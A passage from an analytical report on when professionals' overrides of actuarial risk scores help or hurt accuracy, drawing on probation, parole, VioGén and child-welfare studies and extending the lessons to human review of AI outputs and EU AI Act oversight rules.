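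Meehl's example is convincing because nobody doubts that the leg is broken or that it will keep the man at home. Most reasons for an override are weaker. A probation officer who thinks a man has a bad attitude may be wrong, and even if the officer is right, the attitude may be a poor predictor of whether the man will commit a crime. The officer needs a way to distinguish a reason as strong as the broken leg from an ordinary worry, and Skeem and Monahan's warning that clinicians see "rare" factors too often suggests that this is difficult.

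### When overriding improves accuracy

A useful correction is a case in which the professional is right and the score is wrong. A harmful correction is the reverse. For yes-or-no verdicts, the effect of overriding is simple arithmetic:

*correct cases after overrides = correct cases before + useful corrections − harmful corrections*

Suppose a score's predictions are right for 700 of 1,000 people. Staff reverse 200 predictions, of which 110 were right and 90 were wrong. The number of correct predictions falls to 700 + 90 − 110 = 680.

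The staff in this example were better than chance at finding the score's mistakes, since the score was wrong in 45% of the cases they reversed but only 30% of all cases. If they had reversed 200 cases at random, they would have corrected about 60 errors and introduced about 140, leaving only 620 correct verdicts. Their reversals still lowered accuracy, because reversing verdicts improves accuracy only if the score is wrong in more than half of the reversed cases.

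This is harder to achieve when the score is good.

| Accuracy of the score | Errors among all cases | How much more common errors must be among reversed cases to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 10% | 5 times |
| 99% | 1% | 50 times |

The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no verdict, including one from an AI system. A reviewer whose overrides improve the results of a mediocre AI checker could, with the same skill, worsen the results of a very good one.

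Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. A probation service might decide that missing someone who will offend is four times as bad as flagging someone who won't. If *p* is the chance that a person will offend, changing "no" to "yes" is then worthwhile whenever 4*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, whenever *p* is above 20%. An override could therefore be sensible even if it is probably wrong. But this is just as good a reason to lower the formula's cut-off, which would flag the people with the next-highest scores first.

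### What the pooled studies found

Most risk tools have three or more levels, so researchers usually can't count each rating as right or wrong. Instead, they compare the AUC of the original levels with the AUC of the levels after overrides. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that separately analysed people whose levels were overridden, the AUC was 0.674 before the override (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) and 0.593 after it (0.540 to 0.646).

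The formula's AUC of 0.674 is close to what these tools usually achieve. The professionals presumably overrode the formula because they thought it was wrong, yet it ranked the people in these cases about as well as it ranks people in general, and better than the professionals did.

These figures cover only people whose scores were overridden, so the loss of accuracy across a whole caseload would usually be smaller. They also can't be compared with Chevalier's average of 0.70 for SPJ summary ratings, which covers everyone assessed. SPJ assessors seem to lose no accuracy on average by using their judgment, while professionals who override a score usually lose some, but no study here tested both methods on the same people.

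The AUC among overridden people also can't show whether the group as a whole was more dangerous than the formula predicted. If officers raised everyone in the group by one level, the order within it would stay the same, and so would the AUC. To find that out, researchers have to compare overridden people with others who had the same original level.

### Overrides in US federal supervision

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers. The officers score each person on the 15 items of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). The total, from 0 to 18, places the person in one of four risk levels, which are low, low/moderate, moderate and high.

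Under federal policy, overrides should be rare. The policy allows them for four groups: people convicted of sexual offences, people who are persistently violent, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. An officer can also make a "discretionary" override for another reason, but must justify it in detail. A supervisor must approve every override.

Officers overrode the PCRA for 27,480 people, or 10.6% of the total. Judging by the published counts, about 99% of these overrides raised the risk level. The table sorts the same 27,480 people first by their original level and then by the level their officers chose. The rearrest rates cover any new felony or misdemeanour within two years.

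| Level | People before override | People after override | Rearrest rate before override | Rearrest rate after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 175 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 5,503 | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 5,229 | 4,801 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 33 | 17,001 | 18.2% | 16.9% |
| AUC | | | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Before the overrides, people at the moderate level were rearrested at four times the rate of people at the low level. Afterwards, the moderate and high levels had the same rearrest rate, and 62% of the group were at the high level. The overrides had moved about 6,000 people straight from the lowest level to the highest.

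Much of the loss in predictive accuracy came from one policy, under which officers raised the risk level of 12,321 people because of a sexual offence. Officers put 93% of this group at the high level, which reduced the AUC from 0.66 to 0.51 because a level shared by nearly everyone could barely distinguish those who would offend from those who wouldn't. Discretionary overrides, which depended more on the officer's view of the individual, reduced the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.63. Written override rules can therefore reduce accuracy more than discretion does if they move a whole category of people regardless of their scores.

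Closer supervision may have prevented crimes and so made good overrides look like mistakes. Cohen and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels. That doesn't settle the matter, because both sets describe the same people after the same supervision, so the rate had to be identical.

The people with sexual offence overrides provide a better test. Nearly all of them had the same final level, so differences in supervision are unlikely to explain much of the variation in their rearrest rates. Those rates still rose with the original PCRA level, from 6.5% for low to 16.2% for low/moderate and 25.0% for moderate, so the override discarded useful information. However, the study counted arrests for any crime. An officer who raised someone's level may have been worried about a rare but very serious sexual offence, and these figures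 can't show whether that worry was justified.

Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten's earlier study, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, covered 58,524 people. It found that people whose risk level had been overridden reoffended at similar rates to others at the same original level. So the officers don't seem to have identified people who were more likely to offend than their scores suggested, although closer supervision could again have hidden some of the difference.

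### Why officers overrode the score

The officers' written reasons help explain these results. In the larger federal study, officers most often cited substance abuse for discretionary overrides, in 25.1% of the cases the researchers could classify. Over half of the reasons concerned something the PCRA already measures, such as drug problems, criminal history or employment. If a man gets points for his drug problem and his officer then raises his risk level because of it, the problem counts twice.

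The officers may have believed that the PCRA gives drug problems too little weight. That claim applies to everyone with a drug problem, and researchers can test it with follow-up data. If it is true, the developers should change the weight instead of leaving each officer to correct it.

Some reasons for overrides weren't about risk. Officers raised people's risk levels because those people had to wear a location monitor or pay fines, which means more work for the officer. Sorting people by workload may be sensible, but it makes the risk level less informative about risk.

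The PCRA rated about 22,000 people high, and officers lowered the level for only 33 of them. In Meehl's example, the new fact makes the predicted event less likely, and it would be surprising if almost none of the 22,000 had an illness or another circumstance that greatly reduced their risk. Cohen and colleagues write that many officers want to "err on the side of caution" with people convicted of sexual offences. Officers may also expect more blame for a crime by someone whose level they lowered than for supervising a harmless person too closely. Whatever the cause, officers who almost never lower a level will leave most scores that are too high uncorrected.

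### Results from Canada and Minnesota

Overrides in Ontario followed much the same pattern. Orton and colleagues examined records for 40,539 people assessed with the province's version of the Level of Service Inventory, which combines past offences with current problems. Staff overrode the computed risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. One team member, Wormith, received royalties from a related tool, so the team was not entirely independent, but the federal study found the same problem with a different instrument.

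Overrides can reduce predictive accuracy even when staff lower risk levels more often than they raise them. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 Canadians on probation or released from custody. Staff overrode the level for only 237 of them, lowering it for 144 and raising it for 93, and the AUC among those 237 fell. Raising and lowering levels had different results, which an average for all overrides can hide.

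The results for young people in Quebec are less negative. In *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) examined 597 young people whose youth workers used a version of the inventory for adolescents. The workers overrode the tool's risk level in 32.5% of cases, nearly always to raise it. The AUC was 0.005 to 0.046 higher after the overrides, depending on the type and timing of the offence, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The overrides may have done no measurable harm because the tool predicted reoffending less well here than in earlier meta-analyses, which left more mistakes to correct.

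The Quebec study also raises a concern about fairness. Youth workers were somewhat more likely to raise the level of Black young people than of white young people with the same initial level. The association was small, and it doesn't show why the workers did so. But an override based on a stereotype would be unfair and unlikely to improve accuracy.

In Minnesota, a committee makes the decision. Its members include the head of the prison or treatment facility, a police representative, a treatment professional, a caseworker and someone from victim services. Duwe and Rocque studied people released from the state's prisons in 2012 after sexual offences. The committees had overridden the state's actuarial tool in roughly half of the cases, and the risk levels they assigned predicted new sexual offences significantly less well than the tool's. Involving five people with different expertise evidently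 didn't prevent this loss of accuracy. The evidence is thin, however, because police rearrested only 26 of the 650 people in the full sample for a new sexual offence, and the test of overrides used only 441 of the 650. Duwe also helped develop the tool.

### Did overrides reduce crime in Georgia?

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reports a result that seems to favour overrides. In Georgia, an algorithm gives each parolee a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 5 lead to standard supervision, 6 to 8 to high supervision, and 9 or 10 to specialised supervision. Parole officers can choose a different level. The study covers 8,352 people with scores next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9).

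| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

Stricter overrides were associated with a reoffending rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which other differences the researchers adjusted for. Lenient overrides made no significant difference. With all the adjustments, their estimated effect was a fall of 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so a large increase in reoffending is unlikely.

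The study relies on Georgia's random assignment of parole officers to parolees. But the officers did not choose at random whose scores to override, and the main analysis compares parolees by the officer's decision. A stronger analysis would compare the parolees of strict officers with those of lenient officers, because chance determined which kind of officer each parolee got.

Assamidanov and Powell argue that any bias probably makes stricter overrides look less effective than they are, because officers chose people they considered dangerous. But the people who got stricter supervision, despite having more arrests for violence, had fewer felony arrests overall than those for whom the officer followed the algorithm (5.1 against 5.6), had fewer drug arrests (1.3 against 1.9), and were about a year older. They might have been less likely to be arrested again for any crime even without extra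 supervision, which could make the overrides look more effective than they are. The researchers adjusted for many of these differences, but they could not adjust for what only the officer knew.

If the effect is real, it shows that stricter supervision reduced crime. It doesn't show that officers can recognise risk, because extra supervision might have worked equally well for people chosen at random. The Georgia and federal results are therefore compatible, because an override can make a risk level less accurate and still prevent crime if it leads to more supervision and that supervision works.

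### Adjusting a score with a second set of risk factors

*Assessing the risk of sexual offenders on community supervision* (Hanson, Harris and colleagues, 2007) provides the clearest evidence on how to adjust a score. The researchers trained 156 parole and probation officers in Canada, Alaska and Iowa, who assessed 997 people convicted of sexual offences. They tested both free overrides and a more structured adjustment on the same caseload.

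For the free override, officers first scored the original Static-99, which uses fixed facts about a person's past. They then said whether any exceptional circumstances should raise or lower the result, and briefly explained why. The risk levels after these overrides predicted every type of reoffending less well than the original levels.

The officers also agreed little with expert raters about which cases were exceptional. The experts rated a sample of the files themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two groups reached 0.91 for the Static-99 total but only 0.15 for the override, which was not clearly better than chance. The experts had seen the officers' ratings and used the same files, which should have made agreement easier. In the HCR-20 study by Douglas, Ogloff and Hart, two raters working from files reached 0.61 for their summary ratings on a similar scale. Raters may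 judge a person's overall risk more consistently than they judge whether that person is an exception to a formula.

Officers could also record a "unique" risk factor that they thought mattered for a particular person, such as homelessness. They did so in 75% of the 7,050 short assessments they made during supervision. These factors had no significant link to any type of reoffending. Circumstances exceptional enough to justify overriding a score can't be that common, and the space on the form may have encouraged officers to find something to write.

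The structured adjustment used a second instrument, now called the Stable-2007. It has 13 items on problems that can change over months or years, such as impulsive behaviour, loneliness and poor cooperation with supervision. Officers rated the items, and a fixed table combined the result with the Static-99 level.

| Static-99 level | Few current problems | Moderate problems | Many problems |
|---|---|---|---|
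| Low | Low | Low | Moderate-low |
| Moderate-low | Low | Moderate-low | Moderate-high |
| Moderate-high | Moderate-low | Moderate-high | High |
| High | High | High | Very high |

The combined levels had an AUC of 0.76 for new sexual crimes, compared with 0.74 for the Static-99 alone. When the researchers also counted sexual breaches of supervision conditions, the figures were 0.73 and 0.69. These gains are modest, and the Static-99 figures come from a somewhat larger group. Hanson and colleagues also revised the items and the table after seeing who reoffended, which makes the results look better than they would in a new sample. Their first version, written before they saw those outcomes, had an AUC of 0.71 for sexual crimes. Still, the Stable-2007 score added significantly to the Static-99 for all five types of reoffending they tested.

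This is better evidence for a second formula than for well-informed overrides, which people sometimes take it to support. The officers used their judgment to rate whether a man was lonely or impulsive, but they did not decide how much those problems should change his risk level.

### Which override rules the evidence favours

No study here compared one set of override rules with another, so any recommendation has to be an inference from how overrides went wrong.

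The first requirement for an override should be a specific fact that the score doesn't already include. The officer could name the fact on a form, say where it came from, and check it against the tool's items. More than half of the reasons federal officers gave would have failed that check. The rule would still allow overrides based on a stated plan to reoffend or a disabling illness, and it should apply equally to raising and lowering a level.

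The size of an override also needs a limit. Duwe and Rocque suggest restricting both which cases staff may override and how far they may depart from the tool. One level is a reasonable maximum for most cases. That limit would have stopped federal officers from moving thousands of people from the lowest level to the highest, and no one moves more than one level under Hanson and colleagues' table. A true broken-leg case may justify a bigger change, but such cases should be rare enough for a second person to examine each one.

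A service shouldn't raise the supervision level of a whole category of people unless its own data show that they offend more often than their scores predict, in which case the formula needs changing. The federal system has since changed its policy on sexual offences and now requires officers to complete a thorough background investigation before assigning a supervision level.

Supervision level and risk level should be recorded separately. An officer may have a good reason to see someone every week, such as a location monitor that needs checking, without thinking the person is dangerous. Recording "low risk, weekly visits" allows for the extra visits without changing the risk level.

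Limits on the number of overrides are harder to justify from evidence. Developers of risk tools have suggested a maximum of 10%, or even 2% to 3%, but Cohen and colleagues note that nobody has worked out the best rate. The federal override rate was close to 10%, and supervisors had to approve each override, yet accuracy fell. A cap limits the damage from bad overrides but doesn't improve the ones it allows.

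Overrides could improve accuracy if staff selected better which verdicts to reverse. In the earlier example, staff reversed 200 verdicts, correcting 90 errors and introducing 110. Suppose a stricter rule lets them reverse only 40, and the score is wrong in 28 of those. The number of correct verdicts rises to 700 + 28 − 12 = 716. Compared with the earlier example, staff correct 62 fewer errors but introduce 98 fewer.

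Cohen and colleagues advise against banning overrides, even though a ban would be simpler and the accuracy figures seem to support it, because officers might stop cooperating with the tool. They could supervise low-risk people more closely than their assigned level requires, or change the item ratings until the formula gives the answer they want. Changing the ratings would be worse than an open override, because the record would no longer contain the unaltered score.

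A service that keeps both the original level and the override can later check which was closer to the truth. In AI review, a verdict is often either right or wrong, so an organisation could count useful and harmful corrections directly. Someone other than the reviewer who reversed the verdicts would need to check a sample of those cases. If the AI was right in more than half of the reversed cases of a certain kind, and both kinds of error were equally serious, the organisation should stop allowing that kind of override.

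## How reviewers respond when they are shown a score

US federal officers overrode about one in ten risk levels. An officer who keeps a score may have checked it and agreed, or may not have thought about it. Both cases count the same in an override rate, so researchers have to look at what people do when a score is wrong.

People may accept a score whatever it is, ignore it, or use it selectively. Over-reliance means accepting a score when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that result: omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a false flag despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to use a system's advice, often after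 seeing it make a mistake.

Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in forecasting. Looking for a fault in an AI output is more like diagnosis than predicting violence. Reviewers of AI outputs may therefore be more prone to over-reliance than probation officers, although this is an inference.

### Accepting the score: VioGén in Spain

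Spain's VioGén system estimates whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. After interviewing the woman and checking other evidence, an officer answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether she has told him she wants to leave. A formula gives some answers more weight than others and converts them into a risk level. Until 2025 the levels were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme.

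VioGén is an actuarial tool that ties each risk level to set protection measures, according to *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, from Spain's Ministry of the Interior. A woman at low risk mostly gets follow-up calls, while a woman at extreme risk gets police protection around the clock. According to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, the five-level system required police to reassess a negligible-risk case within 90 days and an extreme-risk case within 72 hours.

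Officers may raise the level if they think it is too low, but the New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* reported that they accept the score about 95% of the time. The newspaper also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The system had scored 55 of them as negligible or low risk. Lobna Hemid told police in January 2022 that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The system gave her a low score, and the police accepted it and gave her no further protection. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death.

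Neither figure proves that officers rely too much on the tool, although the two seem to show them trusting one that often fails. The 95% doesn't show which scores the officers changed. Suppose two police forces each assess 1,000 women, and the formula sets the level too low for 100 women in each group. Force A raises only the levels that are too low, while Force B picks levels to raise at random.

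| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels kept | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Levels raised correctly | 50 | 5 |
| Levels raised unnecessarily | 0 | 45 |
| Levels that stay too low | 50 | 95 |

Both forces keep 95% of the risk levels, but Force A corrects half of the errors and Force B corrects almost none. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study, so officers may behave differently now.

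The 55 out of 98 covers only women who died, so to judge the scores we also need to know how common low scores are among all the women assessed. The New York Times reported that 83% of the 92,000 active cases were at levels indicating little risk. If the scores contained no information, about 81 of the 98 women would have been at those levels, instead of 55. This suggests that women at medium risk or above were almost four times as likely to be killed as women at the lower levels, though the comparison is rough because it mixes active cases from one year with deaths from many years. The true difference could also be larger, since police gave more protection to women at the higher levels.

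The Interior Ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. Killings are also extremely rare among the women assessed. Of about 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007, partners or former partners later killed 247, or 0.03%. (Some accounts give the review's result as 55 of 247, but the ministry has not released the scores of all 247 women.)

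The 55 low scores also don't show what the officers could have known. Hemid was tired during her interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours and staff at her children's school told The New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. An officer with so little information might have rated her risk as low even without a formula. To show that officers rely too much on the score, researchers would have to find cases in which officers kept a level despite good evidence that it was too low. A criminologist at the University of Seville told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how officers use VioGén, and the ministry has rarely given academics access to the data.

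The score can also influence people who did not ask the questions, such as judges. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to court with a black eye to ask for a restraining order against her husband. The judge refused, citing her negligible risk score and his lack of a criminal record, and about a month later he killed her. Other judges seem to give the score less weight. One in Málaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women whom VioGén rates as negligible or low risk.

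The ministry has since replaced the system. The VioGén 2 platform began operating in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The police rules that go with it, Spain's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. They include special procedures for complex cases, such as men who have abused several women. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, describes three main reforms:

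- The lowest risk level no longer exists.
- Officers must collect more information about the woman's circumstances during the interview.
- Women receive personalised protection plans.

Sanz Gallardo expects these reforms to give officers more room for their own judgment. Better interviews could prevent some of the errors that come from missing information. But a formula still produces the level, and the level still determines many of the protection measures, so officers have much the same reasons as before to accept the level.

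Early figures can't show whether the reforms work. Madrid's regional government reported that three of the last four women killed in the region since October 2025 had been rated low risk, but four deaths are too few to judge a system by. Removing the negligible level also means more women are now rated low, so more of the women killed would have a low rating even if the tool were as accurate as before.

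### Ignoring the score: judges in Pennsylvania

Since July 2020, courts in Pennsylvania have had a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, meant to help judges find people suitable for alternatives to the usual sentence. It adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions and sorts people into low, typical and high risk. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 of the state's criminal court judges and found that only two regularly consulted it, and that neither of those two could remember it affecting a decision.

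The judges never saw a score, so this is not quite a case of people ignoring one. After years of public criticism, including warnings about racial bias, the state's sentencing commission removed the risk level from what judges see. For people at low or high risk, the form shows "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a background report. For everyone else it shows "NA".

Many judges had already settled how often they ordered these reports, and nearly half didn't find them useful. Others didn't know where on the form to look. Distrust of algorithms was usually a secondary reason for ignoring the tool, though some judges objected to reducing a person to a number, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Some judges who ignored this tool supported other risk tools, including a more detailed one already used in their county.

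Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. Those who agreed were probably more interested in risk tools than most judges, so it is more striking that they neglected this one. The commission also found in its own analysis that judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

Ignoring a tool can be reasonable. A background report can take 60 days or more, and some defendants wait in jail until it is ready. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". For a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence, following the tool could have done more harm than ignoring it.

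The Spanish and Pennsylvanian tools also differ in which response takes the least effort. A Spanish officer has to complete the questionnaire, and protection measures follow from the risk level unless the officer changes it. A Pennsylvania judge can skip a line on a form without any consequence. This may explain much of the difference in how officers and judges respond to the scores, although no study has compared the two. An organisation that introduces an AI score could likewise expect busy reviewers to tend towards whichever response takes the least work.

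### Using the score selectively: child-welfare calls

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study what people do when a real tool gives them wrong scores. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family, which reflects the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or that someone will call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

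The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data. Most of the scores shown were still close to the correct ones. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The workers responded to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they did not always follow the label, and they departed from it more often when the score was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases shown with the label, and 57% of those that had it only because of an incorrect score.

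They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. These choices seem to have been sensible, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second.

The workers could catch these errors because they had information the tool lacked. They heard the call and could open the original records, which were often correct even when the tool's copy was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would do as well. The same doubt applies to AI review if new reviewers have never done the task without AI.

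The study shows that people can notice when a score comes from bad data, but not that they can improve on a correctly calculated score, which most officers in the override studies failed to do. The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Some differed from the originals because information about a family had changed since the call, not because of the fault.

### Does seeing a score improve people's predictions?

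In the field cases, nobody knows what the same people would have decided without the tool, but experiments can measure this. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of RisCanvi, the main risk tool in Catalan prisons. Prison staff complete RisCanvi's 43 items, usually every six months, and a team then decides using the items and the algorithm's result.

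Most of the 609 participants were recruited online, and the rest were data scientists, criminology students and professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department. Each participant read about 11 people released from prison and predicted who would reoffend. Most participants then saw the algorithm's prediction and could revise their own, but control groups never saw it. The table shows average AUCs for participants who saw risks as percentages.

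| Participants | First prediction | After seeing the algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Online, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Online, third round | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Professionals, first group | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Professionals, second group | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Every group improved, and the first group of professionals did about as well as the algorithm, which had an AUC of about 0.75 on these cases. Participants who saw a score out of ten instead of a percentage improved much less, by 0.02 to 0.04.

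The results are less impressive than the table suggests. The online control groups, which had no help, reached 0.65 in both rounds. Participants who expected to see the algorithm's prediction started lower and ended only 0.01 to 0.02 above the controls. Portela and colleagues suggest that people may have put less effort into their first prediction because they knew they could revise it. But the control groups had only 17 people each, so the difference could be due to chance.

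The professional groups were small too, with 25 and 14 people. All participants judged the same 11 cases, of which only three involved people who had reoffended. Each participant's AUC is therefore based on only 24 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, so ranking one more pair correctly raises it by about 0.04.

Some professionals also described changing the ratings on RisCanvi's items until the result matched their own view of the prisoner. Their acceptance of the final score would then look like reliance on the algorithm, even though the score reflected their own judgment. If Spanish police officers do this with VioGén's questions, the 95% acceptance rate overstates how often they agree with the algorithm.

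### When a human and an AI do worse than one alone

RisCanvi is only one tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a broader picture by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The tasks included medical diagnosis and spotting fake reviews, and most of the experiments did not involve violence risk.

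The team expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse.

| The combination compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did better alone, where that was the human | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
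| Whichever did better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. An organisation that only compares its reviewers with and without AI would therefore see an improvement and might not discover that the AI alone would have done better.

In one of two experiments by the same researchers, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In the other, which used pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when the AI is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Their suggestion fits how overrides work in such systems,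 since a weak reviewer of an accurate AI will probably reverse more right answers than wrong ones.

The results behind this average varied widely between experiments. Losses appeared mainly in tasks where people chose between set options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting an output. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but this gain could be due to chance. The AI systems tested date from 2023 or earlier. As AI gets better than people at more tasks, more reviewers may be in the situation in the last row of the table, unless they have information or skills that the AI lacks.

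### Whether feedback helps

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. In a typical study, a person judged 30 cases in one session without practising first or finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

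Feedback made the clearest difference when the AI also explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, the combination did better than the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), but the 95% credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). The estimated difference between the two was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

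A plausible reason is that an explanation makes an answer seem more convincing whether or not it is right. Someone who later learns the correct answer can work out which explanations to trust. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Also, only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, compared with 148 that had explanations alone.

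Reviewers of AI outputs can usually get feedback sooner than parole officers, who may wait years to learn whether a prediction about violence was right. If Berger and colleagues are right, regularly reviewing cases with known answers would help reviewers of AI outputs, but this still needs a direct experiment.

### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees a score first may interpret all later evidence in light of it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Having the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the score can reduce this effect. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, recommended this approach for VioGén in an interview with The New York Times.

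*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. They received its advice either before or after giving their own judgment. Incorrect advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when it came first.

Judging first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They may have become attached to their first answers. Recording these answers did not make the task take longer.

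Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several methods of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the methods that reduced over-reliance most, so an organisation that introduces one can expect complaints.

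These experiments suggest that reviewers are less influenced by a score if they make their own judgment before seeing it. Judging first helps most when the score is often wrong and the reviewer is good at the task, and it can hurt when the score is usually right. Portela and colleagues' results also suggest that reviewers may not take a first judgment seriously if they know they can change it. An organisation could reduce this problem by withholding the score in some randomly chosen cases, so that the first judgment is sometimes final, though none of these studies tested this.

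Recording a reviewer's first judgment is also useful even if it doesn't improve the final one. Suppose a reviewer marks an output as faulty, sees that the AI rated it sound, and changes the verdict to match. If the output later fails, the organisation can see from the record that the reviewer gave up a correct judgment. Without the first judgment, it would see only that the reviewer and the AI had both missed the fault.

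### What EU law requires

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. VioGén uses facts about a reported attack, so the ban probably doesn't apply to it.

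Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Sanz Gallardo counts AI used in justice and security among the high-risk systems. But a simple points formula may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people.

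EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those police use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. High-risk systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then. Spanish and Catalan authorities may therefore not have to meet these requirements for several years.

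Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement*, argues that the Act's oversight requirement doesn't work in practice for VioGén and RisCanvi, because officials defer to the score and fear blame for departing from it. That conclusion comes from laws, technical assessments and official documents, not from an experiment on officials' decisions. The general evidence that people over-rely on algorithms is stronger than the evidence that officials over-rely on these two systems.

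### Can required oversight make a bad tool look safe?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that they assign people a task most people can't do reliably. Studies have found that automation bias persists even when people have training and clear instructions to check the system, so a legal duty to make reviewers aware of the bias, as in Article 14, may change little.

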